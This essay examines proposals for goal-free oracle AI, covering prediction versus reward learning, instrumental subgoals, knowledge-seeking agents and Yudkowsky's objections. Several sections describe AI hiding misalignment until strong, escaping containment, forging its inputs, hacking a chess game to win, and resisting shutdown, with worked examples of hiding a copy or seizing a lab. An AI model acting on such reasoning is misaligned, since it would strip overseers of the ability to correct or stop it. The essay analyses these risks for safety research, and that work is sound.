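# AI systems built only to understand, with no goals of their own

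## Oracles, agents and goals

The leading AI companies are building systems that take a task from a person, plan the steps and carry them out, often with little supervision. Some researchers have proposed a different kind of advanced AI, which would model the world in great detail and answer questions about it but have no goals in it. It could estimate whether a drug will work or a bridge will hold without having any preference about the outcome. The proposal assumes that engineers could build an intelligent system without also giving it motivation.

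The main appeal of AI systems without goals is safety. Many of the worst scenarios for advanced AI begin with a very capable system pursuing a goal its makers did not intend, which a system without goals would not do. Sceptics question whether a system can think well without goals, and whether goals might form during training even if nobody puts them there.

### Basic terms

An *oracle* is an AI system that does not act in the world except by answering questions, as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom described it in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). A chatbot that can only reply is roughly an oracle, but one that also has an email account and permission to run programs is not. The 2023 essay *Underspecification of Oracle AI* extends the term to generative models, which produce new text or images resembling the data they learned from.

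An *agent* is a system that selects its outputs for the effects they will have in the world, and its *goal* is the outcome this selection favours. Agency comes in degrees. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the degree depends on how strongly a system pursues goals, how intelligent it is, and its "affordances", the range of actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost wholly paralysed, may be very intelligent and still have almost no way to affect the world.

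A system can have a goal in this sense without having feelings and without the goal appearing in its code. Some chess programs explicitly search possible continuations for one that wins. A neural network with enough training can propose a strong move without such a search, and its tendency to play for a win is then learned rather than written by a programmer.

Restricting a system to answering questions does not, on its own, ensure that it has no goals. "Oracle" describes a system's output and "agent" describes how the system selects it, so one system can be both. An oracle that picked its answers in order to push readers towards some result would be an agent that acts only through its answers.

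A *world-model* is the internal representation a system uses to predict how things are and will be. A *training signal* is the quantity used to adjust a system while it learns, and the choice of signal matters a great deal to the proposal.

### Learning by prediction and learning by reward

Modern AI systems acquire their knowledge through training, rather than having engineers write it by hand. Training starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable settings. An automatic procedure changes these settings little by little so that the network does better on some measure. Bengio and colleagues describe learning as a search for a function that performs well on such a measure. Today's general-purpose systems are trained mainly on how well they predict the rest of a truncated text and how much human graders like their answers.

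In learning by prediction, also called self-supervised learning, the training procedure hides part of the data, the network guesses the hidden part from the rest, and the procedure adjusts the network according to the size of the error. This simple exercise can teach a network a lot because better prediction requires a better world-model. Byrnes (2019) points out in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* that to predict the next frames of a film in which a rock is falling, a system must in effect have learned that the rock will stop when it reaches the ground. If a character announces that she is about to sit down, a good prediction has her looking for a chair.

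In reinforcement learning, or learning by reward, the system produces an action or an answer, the result is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the usual mathematical form, training pushes the system to maximise the total reward it can expect in future, with distant rewards counting for less. A chess program rewarded for winning learns to choose moves because of what they lead to. This is very close to the definition of an agent given above, which is why advocates of goal-free AI are wary of reward.

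According to Byrnes, reinforcement learning produces a world-model joined to an output channel and optimises the two together. Prediction produces "more-or-less just a bare world model", and engineers can decide afterwards how to put questions to it. Rewarding a system for good answers also requires knowing which answers are good, but the most valuable questions are those that nobody can answer. A grader may make mistakes, and the system may learn to exploit them. Predictions can instead be checked against the hidden part of the data.

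Byrnes quotes Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, who compared intelligence to a cake in which self-supervised learning is the cake itself and reinforcement learning the cherry on top. If LeCun is right about the proportions, a system trained by prediction alone, without reinforcement learning, would lose little. But training only on prediction does not guarantee a system without goals. Most of the text these systems learn from was written by people with goals, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, think that learning to imitate human writing plausibly leads to imitating human drives, including self-preservation. Byrnes later became less confident that training by prediction rules out manipulation.

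### Belief and preference

A forecast that gives a 70% chance of rain does not recommend any action. A walker who prefers to stay dry will take an umbrella, while a gardener whose beans need water may be pleased and go out without one. The same belief leads to different actions because the two people want different things, and someone wholly indifferent to the weather would not act on it at all.

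Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, makes the split exact. It scores an act A by its expected utility:

EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o)

The formula multiplies the probability of each possible outcome if one performs the act by the outcome's utility, a number for how strongly the person prefers it, and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella and a 60% chance of rain. Suppose instead that the chance is 70%, and that a walker assigns 10 to being dry with free hands, 5 to being dry but carrying an umbrella, and 0 to being wet. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it is worth 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the walker should take it. A second walker ranks the outcomes in the same order but minds getting wet less, assigning it 4 instead of 0. Leaving the umbrella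 is then worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8, so this walker should leave it at home.

Both walkers accept the forecast. The probabilities come from a world-model, but the utilities come from elsewhere, and without them there is no expected utility to calculate. The probabilities already cover the consequences of acts, such as the chance of getting wet if one leaves the umbrella behind. A system could therefore predict everything that would follow from each available choice without favouring any of them. The proposal for goal-free AI is, roughly, to build a system that supplies the probabilities and leave the utilities to people.

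Philosophers have a much older version of this distinction. *Direction of Fit* (2013), an encyclopedia entry, describes the idea that a belief is meant to fit the world, whereas the world is meant to change to fit a desire. Many philosophers use this idea to support David Hume's claim that belief never moves anyone to act without some desire. *Desire and Motivation*, a PhilPapers guide to the literature, mentions opponents of this claim called "besire" theorists, who deny that motivation always needs a separate desire.

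An engineer does not have to settle that dispute. Hume's claim is about human motivation, and the engineer only needs to be able to build some system in which the two parts are separate. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom notes that the thesis could hold even if Hume were wrong.

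However, the orthogonality thesis supports the proposal less than it may seem to. Bostrom claims that an intelligent system could have more or less any goal, which does not imply that it could have no goal. He also uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and the last two are hard to describe without mentioning an end.

### Why almost any goal can be dangerous

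The best-known reason to leave goals out comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it would rate any action that permits a shutdown very badly. More computing power would improve its chess, which gives it a reason to take over other machines. It also has a reason to guard its goal, because its future games would suffer if someone rewrote it. Nobody programmed these behaviours, and they don't require fear or malice.

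Such intermediate aims, which are useful for almost any goal, are called *instrumental subgoals*. Bostrom generalised the argument and listed preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring more resources. He also objected to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, he observed, but nobody has a drive to do it. An agent that places no value on its own survival may still have reason to survive because doing so helps it achieve another goal.

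An agent with a modest goal may still keep using resources after reaching it. Bostrom imagines an agent that needs to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check and recheck that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check raises the probability of success by less than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and no other action would raise it more, the agent has no reason to stop.

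Bostrom limits the argument to agents whose goals extend some way into the future. He adds that resources are worth gathering only if the agent has the technology to use them and can obtain them without too much effort, and that rivals may already hold them. Even intelligence can use more resources than it is worth. The sea squirt, for example, swims as a larva, then fixes itself to a rock and digests part of its own brain. The argument supports predictions about the general direction of behaviour across a wide range of goals and circumstances, but not about particular actions.

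A capable agent with even a slightly wrong goal is a concern because people usually correct a faulty machine by switching it off or changing what it does, and an agent has instrumental reasons to prevent both. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways the goal can turn out wrong. Designers may specify it badly, because nobody can state in full what counts as acceptable behaviour. Or the specification may be sound, but the system may learn a different goal that produces the same behaviour during training and different behaviour later. Bengio and colleagues add that an agent weaker than the people around it would have reason to hide a mismatch until it was strong enough to act.

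Some critics think the chess robot example is confused. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), an essay on a Utrecht University website, argues that an algorithm's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined. On this view, a chess program searches over chess moves, so no amount of computation will lead it to consider its power cable.

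This is correct for an ordinary chess program, and Omohundro's choice of example invites the objection. But he defines an intelligent system much more broadly, as one that takes whatever actions in the world are most likely to achieve its goal, and the objection weakens as the range of possible actions grows. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* recounts that an AI model facing certain defeat at chess hacked the computer to win, so its options went beyond legal moves. A single episode cannot show how general the tendency is, and a model that learned from human writing may have been copying people who cheat.

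The argument applies only to an agent with a goal and a world-model broad enough to include the off switch. One remedy is to keep the system narrow, like a chess program that represents only the board. An AI built only to understand would instead have a broad world-model but no goal.

### Containment, and training without motives

Early work on oracles assumed that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, might one day exist, and asked how people could use it without losing control. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warn that such a system could direct the future according to flawed goals, and note that giving it the right ones has proved harder than researchers expected. They therefore consider limiting it to answering questions, and examine methods of control that might enforce the limit. They conclude that even this narrow use presents considerable challenges.

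If a boxed system has goals, it probably has an instrumental reason to get out, since escaping would help it achieve them. Omohundro warned that a capable system would treat any barrier to its goals as another problem to solve, and he thought it hopeless to block the routes one at a time. The confinement would have to hold against a system more resourceful than the people who designed it. Even a system on a sealed computer can affect the world through its answers if people read them.

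The second tradition tries to ensure that the AI has no motive to escape its box. Bengio and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that earlier work sought to contain a fully formed superintelligence, whereas they would train the AI inside the box so that it is highly unlikely to develop preferences at all. The difficulty is then to show that no motives formed during training. Good answers alone cannot show this, because an agent with something to hide would also give good answers. The two traditions can be combined, and the 2026 design keeps a check between the system and its users.

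Two versions of the second approach are the most developed. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) proposes a system whose world-model contains no concept of "me", so that it might represent the computer it runs on without representing that computer as itself. The Scientist AI, a design from Bengio and colleagues at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, would learn to explain the world and assign probabilities to statements about it. Its training would never favour an answer because of the answer's effects.

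## Three meanings of wanting only to understand

An AI that "only wants to understand" could be any of three different kinds of system. For example, a computer might forecast the temperature in a greenhouse and also control its heater. A *knowledge-seeking agent* wants to learn, so it might run the heater at odd hours to find out how the greenhouse responds, even if that killed the plants. A *prediction-seeking agent* wants its forecasts to come true, so it could forecast 20 degrees and use the heater to hold the greenhouse there. An *indifferent predictor* would make the accurate forecasts it was trained to make, and would have no reason to use the heater.

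Only the indifferent predictor fits the proposal for goal-free AI. The other two choose actions for their effects, which makes them agents. In the expected-utility formula, they have a utility U as well as probabilities, and it makes little difference that U depends on what they know or how well they predict instead of on the number of paperclips.

### How a knowledge-seeking agent works

Knowledge-seeking agents have an exact mathematical theory. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an agent that needs no teacher to reward it and aims to explore its whole world optimally. It is related to AIXI, a theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every hypothesis about its surroundings that a computer program could express, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in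 *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, note that knowledge-seeking agents differ from such reward-seekers only in their utility functions, so they form beliefs and make plans in the same way.

To seek knowledge, an agent needs a way to measure it. The agent gives each hypothesis h a weight w(h), and the weights add up to 1. Its uncertainty is the entropy of these weights:

Ent(w) = −Σ w(h) × log₂ w(h)

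Two equally likely hypotheses give 1 bit of uncertainty, four give 2 bits, and a single certain one gives 0. The information gain from an observation is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. Since the agent has to choose an action A before it sees the result, it uses the expected gain:

Expected gain of A = Σ w(h) × Σ P(e, given h and A) × log₂ [P(e, given h and A) / P(e, given A)]

The first sum runs over the hypotheses and the second over the possible observations e. P(e, given A) is the agent's overall forecast, the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. The inner sum, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one hypothesis's forecast is from that average. An action is therefore informative when the hypotheses give different forecasts of its result.

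A wall switch is equally likely to be connected to a lamp or not. The overall forecast gives a 50% chance that pressing the switch will light the lamp, but the chance is 100% if the switch is connected and 0% if it isn't. The logarithm is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 in both cases, so the press has an expected gain of 1 bit. If the agent tosses a coin instead, heads has a 50% chance under both hypotheses, so the logarithm is log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0 and the toss gives no information about the switch. A test that correctly shows whether the switch is connected nine times out of ten has an expected gain of about 0.53 bits.

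Orseau's 2011 agent used a simpler measure, which favoured observations that its overall forecast made improbable. This works in a world without chance events, where only the agent's ignorance can make an observation surprising. In a world with chance events, the measure also rewards noise, so the coin toss scores 1 bit, as much as pressing the switch, and a roll of an eight-sided die scores 3. Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that the agent might stare at a detuned television forever.

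Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, replace surprise with information gain and cover worlds that include chance. They show that the new agent does not mistake noise for information, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take.

The last result is unusual. A reward-seeker with the same starting beliefs learns the consequences of its own behavior, but Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that it does not generally learn what its other options would have led to. They also report that in worlds without chance events, the value of what each knowledge-seeker does converges in the long run to the best achievable value.

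These theorems describe ideal knowledge-seekers, and a real system trained to be curious might behave differently. Leike and Hutter show that a program can approximate a knowledge-seeker only in a weak sense. Its answers eventually settle close to the right ones, but nobody can tell when they have done so.

### Knowledge cannot be forged

The best argument for building such an agent is that it has little to gain from faking its own observations. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagined giving four kinds of agent a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. The reward-seeking agent sets its reward to the maximum. An agent with a specific goal feeds itself the observations that would signal success. The knowledge-seeker has no lasting use for the box, because it already knows whatever it would write there and so would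 learn nothing. Ring and Orseau argue for most of these claims informally, without full proofs, but the reasoning about the knowledge-seeker is simple and hard to fault.

They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a general AI, because only it behaves as its designers intended. This does not make it safe. A reward-seeker with a delusion box, which lets it forge its own inputs, may lose interest in most of the world apart from whatever threatens the box. Forged inputs can't satisfy a knowledge-seeker, so it has to keep investigating the world.

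### Why it resists shutdown

Suppose a knowledge-seeker can gain 0.1 bits a day by watching the world through the instruments its operators have connected. If it seized a laboratory and ran its own experiments, it would gain 5 bits a day. If it were shut down, it would gain 0. Over 1,000 days, it would gain 100 bits by watching, 5,000 by seizing the laboratory and 0 if shut down.

No option can be worth less than shutdown, because the *expected* gain is a weighted sum of Kullback-Leibler divergences, and *AIXIjs* (2017) gives the standard result that these are never negative. A single observation can still leave the agent less certain than before, for example when a strange test result revives an explanation it had almost ruled out.

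Now suppose the operators announce that they will permanently switch the agent off tomorrow. Complying is worth 0 bits. Hiding a copy that has a 1% chance of surviving and watching quietly for 1,000 days is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1 bit. A failed attempt also leaves the agent with 0, so even a tiny chance of success makes resistance the better choice.

The case for seizing the laboratory is weaker. If a failed attempt leads to shutdown, the agent compares a certain 100 bits with 5,000 bits multiplied by the chance of success, so the attempt has the higher expected gain once that chance exceeds 2%. However, the example assumes that there is always more to learn. On average an agent can't gain more bits than its initial uncertainty, and if that were only 50 bits, it could collect all of them in 500 days by watching quietly. It would then have no reason to risk attacking the laboratory unless it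 valued early knowledge more than late, or some facts could be learned only through experiments, as many can. In every version of the example, it would still resist a shutdown that came before it had finished learning.

Ring and Orseau reached a similar conclusion in a different way. When they allowed the environment to alter or delete the agent's code, the knowledge-seeker tried to survive, and the threat of death made it more cautious. It did not come to care only about survival, because merely staying switched on teaches it nothing.

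Designers could try to remove the incentive by changing the reward scale. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that idealised agents avoid death if their rewards are positive and seek it if they are negative. Subtracting 6 from the reward for each day of operation would make watching worth −5.9, the laboratory −1 and shutdown 0, so the agent would prefer shutdown. But the paper warns that an agent bent on destroying itself is also a safety risk. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) raises the possibility that an agent whose goal is to shut down may learn to value the steps towards shutdown, and then stay on to keep taking them.

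Another remedy is to give the agent more than one goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects to the usual argument on the grounds that even if survival helps with one of an agent's goals, it may not help with all of them taken together. An agent that valued obeying a shutdown order at 10,000 bits would obey in the example above. The objection is sound, but it can't help an agent that wants *only* to understand, which has no second goal to weigh against the first. Adding one brings back the problem of choosing good goals, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

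### Would a curious AI spare humanity?

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, has argued that curiosity would protect people from a superintelligence. The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity* quotes him, in early 2026, as saying that "maximally curious AI is the safest AI". He reasons that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would preserve humans because they are more interesting than dust and asteroids.

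Musk made the argument at greater length to the biographer Walter Isaacson in October. In an edited Chinese translation, Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* ("Musk's latest interview", 2026), he says that a curious system would treat human civilisation as a valuable product of evolution, and that humans living on several planets would give it far more to study than a lifeless universe. He also expects people to lose the power to give such a system orders, and compares them to chimpanzees in a nature reserve, whom humans mostly leave alone.

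The theory of knowledge-seeking agents lends this some support. Killing every human would destroy a rich source of information, and an agent that expected to have better instruments later would have reason to preserve it. Orseau also told Muehlhauser that the 2013 agent would probably not stay on one source of information for too long, and might return to a source after exploring elsewhere. Such an agent could plausibly have reason to keep some humans alive to study again.

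But saying that humans are "more interesting than asteroids" compares them with only one alternative. Suppose that studying an asteroid yields 1 bit of information a day, watching free humans yields 10, and running controlled experiments on captive humans yields 50. A knowledge-seeker would choose the experiments, because its utility function includes no penalty for suffering. Medical researchers find mice interesting and still harm them in experiments. The agent might also learn most of what it wanted from a few thousand people and use the rest of the planet for telescopes. Its reluctance to enter traps would not protect humans either, because a trap in the theory is a situation in which the agent itself can no longer learn.

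The agent's interest in humans also runs out, because each thing it learns about them leaves less to learn. Their survival would be precarious, since it would depend on their remaining more informative than whatever else the agent could do with the same land and energy. Musk came close to this idea when discussing whether the world is a simulation. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'*, he told Isaacson that boring simulations would be cut short and that the most important thing was "don't be boring".

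In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls Musk's ideas about alignment confused at best and says Musk no longer seems very concerned about whether humans survive, so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. If that is a fair reading, the curiosity argument has to prove less to convince Musk than to convince most people. But Musk still counts himself on the human side, and he told Isaacson that the threat to humanity's existence remains. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’* reports that he joked, "I hope AI is nice to us."

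His most recent statement moves away from curiosity. In a Tablet magazine podcast released on 1 December 2026 (translated in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈*, 2026, under the same heading as the October interview), he suggested that an AI's objective could be to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. This goal is about people, and an AI would not need it if its curiosity reliably protected them. An AI with this goal would need to know what counts as freedom and how to weigh one person's freedom against another's.

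Musk's claim also depends on the AI being an agent. A system preserves a civilisation because it prefers one future to another. An indifferent predictor would have no reason to spare or harm humanity.

### Wanting to be right, and merely being accurate

The prediction-seeking agent in Ring and Orseau's paper earns one point each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It uses the delusion box to feed itself a sequence it can predict perfectly, such as endless zeros, and so stops observing the world, even though its goal sounds like an ideal scientist's.

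The reason is that such an agent makes prediction errors as it learns. Each error rules out at least half of the remaining weight of its hypotheses, so it makes about ten errors in identifying a world that started with a weight of one in a thousand. Recognising that it has a delusion box takes fewer errors than working out all the details of the world outside, and once the box is running it need not make any more. The same agent would also choose to enter a trap in which every observation was identical. A knowledge-seeker would see no value in the box or the trap. An agent that avoids prediction errors and can control more than its own senses could instead make the world match its predictions.

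A prediction-seeker is easy to confuse with an indifferent predictor because prediction error matters to both. A prediction-seeker uses the error to choose actions that it expects will lead to fewer errors in future. With an indifferent predictor, the training procedure uses the error to adjust the network's settings, and the resulting network simply turns a question into an answer. Similarly, a factory adjusts a thermometer's scale until its readings match a reference, but the thermometer does not heat the bathwater to make its reading correct.

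The thermometer analogy is limited because a thermometer is too simple to have goals, and a large neural network may not be. Training for accuracy could conceivably produce a network that wants to be accurate, and its good answers would not show whether it had that goal.

### Optimising inside a computation and through the world

In the comments on his 2019 post, Byrnes distinguished two places where optimisation can happen. The distinction responds to the objection that an indifferent predictor is impossible because a good predictor has to optimise something, and strong optimisation is what makes agents dangerous. Any running program can be described in two ways: in what Byrnes called "Algorithm Land", it may be sorting a list of numbers, while in the real world transistors are switching on and off. A search for the most probable next word takes place in Algorithm Land. A system optimises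 through the real world if, for example, it writes a certain value to memory *because* a person will read it and respond in a certain way. Byrnes regards only this second kind of search, carried out with foresight, as unusually dangerous.

A chess program is the clearest case in his favour. It optimises, but only over moves on a board. Physically, a brilliant move is just another pattern of transistor activity. A pattern of memory use that happened to send out radio signals might have large effects in the room, but it would be meaningless in the chess calculation.

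An AI built to understand everything would be less narrow, because its world-model would be a rough copy of the real world inside Algorithm Land. A search within its computation could therefore follow causes and effects in the real world. Byrnes set world-modelling programs aside when he introduced the distinction. He argued that, to plan through the real world, such a program would also need to know how its own computation connects to that world, so he wanted to leave out the self-model.

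With a broad system, it helps to ask what options the search considers and how it ranks them. A medical program might search thousands of diseases for the one that best explains a patient's symptoms. The search is about the real world, but it ranks diagnoses by how well they fit the evidence. If the program ranked them by how likely the doctor was to accept them, it would be optimising for an effect on the doctor. The two programs could have the same medical knowledge and often give the same diagnosis.

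Evolution is a harder test because it has no world-model, foresight or idea of itself, yet it has produced organisms that protect themselves, reproduce and compete for resources. One commenter offered it to Byrnes as a counterexample. Byrnes replied that a system might come to preserve itself in three ways. It might do so occasionally by chance. It might start by chance and then do so more often because it worked, as bacteria do when a useful mutation spreads. Or it might do so deliberately from the start, as people do. He placed his proposed oracle in the first group. On his account, optimisation needs a causal path from "this action had that result" to taking the action more often, and in evolution DNA provides that path.

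Evolution optimises through the real world without planning, so a lack of foresight does not rule out self-preserving behaviour. Another commenter applied this to prediction systems. If organisations shut down the systems that give unwelcome answers and copy the ones that please them, the surviving systems may share a bias that helps them survive, though none of them aimed for it. Byrnes compared this to camera makers copying the features their engineers like, which worries nobody. The comparison is less comforting when the copied feature is a tendency to reassure whoever pays for the predictions, rather than a better lens.

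It is less clear how far blind selection could go. One commenter imagined a program whose only purpose is to fill memory with zeros. By luck it finds a security flaw that lets it write to other programs' memory, then finds that it can get zeros over the network, and eventually it floods the world's communications. Byrnes thought such disasters astronomically unlikely without foresight, and the commenter admitted that the story involved a lot of luck. Selection can build up a long chain of steps only if each step helps by itself, as each small improvement did in the evolution of the eye. A single useful step is much easier to find. The same commenter recalled a program that won a contest by claiming so much memory that its rivals on the same machine ran out.

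An indifferent predictor must therefore neither search over the effects of its own answers nor be trained on those effects. A forecasting system retrained every month on its readers' satisfaction would fail the second condition, even if no part of the network had ever represented a reader.

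## Whether thinking requires motives

An indifferent predictor answers questions without choosing anything for its effects on the world. Some critics doubt that a capable system could work like this, because solving a hard problem involves a long series of choices. A doctor facing strange symptoms can't work through every known disease, so she has to decide which possibilities to pursue and when to stop. If decisions like these require a goal, no system could think well without one.

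The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that even a superintelligence built only to answer questions would need "goals in order to decide how to think". It would have to plan how to acquire knowledge, condense its data and pick a good answer from a vast number of bad ones. It would also have to improve its own code, since Yudkowsky assumed that this is how it would become so intelligent. He thought people overlook this because answering a question feels effortless. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't notice wanting anything, but they implicitly wanted to answer, and had earlier wanted a watch enough to buy one.

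### From choosing thoughts to acquiring computers

The argument has four steps. A system with limited time to think must choose what to compute next. It chooses whatever is most useful for some end. Choosing this way amounts to having a goal. Even a modest goal, such as answering a question well, gives the system reason to act outside its own computation, for example by acquiring more computers.

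The need to choose which possibilities to check is hard to dispute. Suppose whether a bridge will hold depends on 100 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a particular bolt has rusted. These facts have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need roughly 40 trillion years to check them all.

Shane, a commenter on the essay, described a system that would avoid choosing by combining all its data into one enormous probability distribution and then halting. People could then look up whatever they wanted to know. He admitted that it would need a "thought-experiment-crazy-sized computer". His example shows that knowledge does not logically require a goal, but a machine that people could build would have to be selective.

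However, much of the selecting can happen before the machine starts thinking. A programmer can write a rule, such as "check the most heavily loaded parts first", and the program will follow it without estimating how useful anything is. Selecting can also happen during training. A typical neural network does about the same amount of arithmetic for every word it reads, and training has already adjusted that arithmetic to give good predictions.

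Yudkowsky recognised that whether choosing by usefulness counts as having a goal is partly a question of words, but he insisted that a strong optimisation pressure must be present somewhere. Shane compared his imagined system to GZIP, a program that compresses files. Compression is closely related to prediction, because a program can make a file smaller if it can predict what comes next. GZIP searches for short descriptions, but it would be odd to say that it wants them. Another commenter, Vladimir, replied that forming accurate beliefs is a goal like any other, and brings with it the usual subgoal of acquiring resources. Whether he was right about the resources matters much more than whether the word "goal" applies.

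### A fixed budget and a single question

Suppose a program must estimate the probability that a bridge will hold. It can use 1,000 units of computing before it must answer and stop. Four calculations would help, and the program has a rough estimate of how much each would reduce its expected error.

| Calculation | Cost in units | Reduction in error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of the cables | 400 | 8 |
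| Wind | 400 | 5 |
| Traffic | 600 | 6 |
| Foundations | 200 | 3 |

The best plan is to examine the cables, the wind and the foundations, which uses the whole budget and reduces the error by 16 points. The program has chosen its thoughts by how useful they are for an end. With 600 more units, it could also have examined the traffic and reduced the error by 22 points, but it has no option to acquire more units, so the shortfall doesn't affect what it does.

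The program could also have a fifth option, which is to use 100 of its 1,000 units to send a message to a data centre that immediately supplies another 1,000. It would then have 1,900 units, enough for all four calculations, so the same rule for choosing would favour sending the message. The program's choice would change because it had another option, even though its end was the same as before.

Whether to send the message also depends on the number of questions. If the extra computing arrives only in time for the next question, a program with a single question to answer should not send the message, because doing so leaves 900 units, which allow a reduction of only 13 points instead of 16. Over ten such questions, ignoring the message gives 160 points. Sending it during the first question gives 13 points and then 22 for each of the other nine, or 211 in total. A program that maximizes its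 total would therefore give a worse answer now to get more computing later.

A system that cares only about its current answer has no reason to make that trade, but it could still benefit from help that arrives before the answer is due. A commenter on *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* (2022) pointed out that such a system might begin its answer, wait until something else had changed the world in its favour, and then finish. A fixed budget prevents this if the clock keeps running while the system waits and the system cannot alter it.

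Choosing thoughts by their usefulness therefore leads a system to seek more computers only when its options include actions in the outside world and the benefits of those actions arrive in time to count. The system Yudkowsky imagined was open-ended in both respects, since it would make a billion changes to its own code and still be answering questions at the end.

*How (and why) would an AI develop a desire to escape* tries to close this gap by arguing that a system looking for the most accurate answer will examine every possibility, including escape from its box, and will choose escape if that gives the best match between its answer and reality. But this argument works only for a system that can act on whatever it considers. The bridge program could describe in detail how a thief might steal the bridge's cables, but it could not steal them itself.

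Leaving out options for acting on the outside world is also safer than adding a goal of not using them. Yudkowsky considered an AI that assigns infinite negative utility to any effect on the world other than its answers. Every computation moves electrons, and a spinning disk exerts a tiny gravitational pull on everything around it, so every option would score minus infinity. The AI could not rank its options, and nobody could predict how it would behave. The example supports Yudkowsky's claim that giving an oracle the right goals would be hard, though he did not claim that building one was impossible.

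### Options that nobody listed

In the bridge example a programmer wrote the list of options, but nobody writes such a list for a large neural network. According to *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a capable predictor already makes thousands of decisions a second about which inputs to attend to, which computations to prioritise and when to stop, and training has shaped all of them to serve accuracy. If the system later became able to break into the hardware it runs on, it would naturally extend its habits and use that ability for accuracy. The post treats this as a default assumption, not a confident forecast.

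This is a stronger argument than Yudkowsky's because it doesn't depend on the designers having supplied a dangerous option. But it assumes that a habit of managing computation would extend to managing the world. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* describes this as the difference between forecasting consequences within one domain and following them across domains. A person can see that a chess move may win a game, that the game may win a tournament, and that the prize money would pay for a hire car to fetch milk from the supermarket. Deciding to examine the cables first and the wind second requires only forecasting within one domain. Acquiring a data centre would require the system to connect its present calculation to a particular machine, and that machine to the people who control it.

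A system could know a great deal about data centres without connecting that knowledge to itself, which is why Byrnes wanted to leave out the self-model. Vladimir reached a similar view later in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay. He wondered why an ordinary computer running a complicated program is no more dangerous than a rock, and guessed that an AI becomes invasive when it can view its own hardware and the outside world as parts of the same process.

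Another commenter on the 2022 post objected that developers fit predictors to past observations. A network that gave a worse prediction to arrange better conditions for later ones would be penalised for the worse prediction, and with a fixed set of data it would never gain from the better conditions. Training would therefore tend to remove the behaviour. The reply was that a sufficiently capable system could behave perfectly during training and differently afterwards. This concern is about what training can fail to reveal, and it would remain even if the system had no need to choose its thoughts.

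### Drives and attention in the brain

The human brain is the best thinker known and is full of motives, but Byrnes's *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* suggests that an AI may need few or none. Citing *On Intelligence* by the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins and *Surfing Uncertainty* by the philosopher Andy Clark, Byrnes described the brain as learning mainly by predicting what it will see, hear and feel next. It also learns by reward, which teaches it that "cake is good, death is bad". He suspected that engineers could copy the learning by prediction, discard most or all of the learning by reward, and still have a system that worked well.

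Byrnes gave the example of Einstein, who he said arrived at relativity by searching through models in his head rather than by trying things out in the world and being rewarded for some of them. Einstein altered and recombined these models and kept those that gave simple and accurate predictions. A program could select models in the same way without wanting anything. Byrnes accepted that without a reward signal the system might need something else to determine which parts of the world it modeled most accurately. He suggested that programmers could write this part by hand, though he said he was not very confident about it.

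A hand-written rule for directing attention would have a safety advantage, because people could read it and see that it didn't mention computers or power. But a good rule is hard to write. A rule that directed effort wherever predictions were worst would get stuck on noise, like the curious agent in front of a detuned television. Directing effort wherever predictions were improving fastest would avoid this, but might neglect a problem that shows no progress for years before it is solved. The ideal rule would favour whatever is relevant to the question, but finding out what is relevant is often most of the work of answering it.

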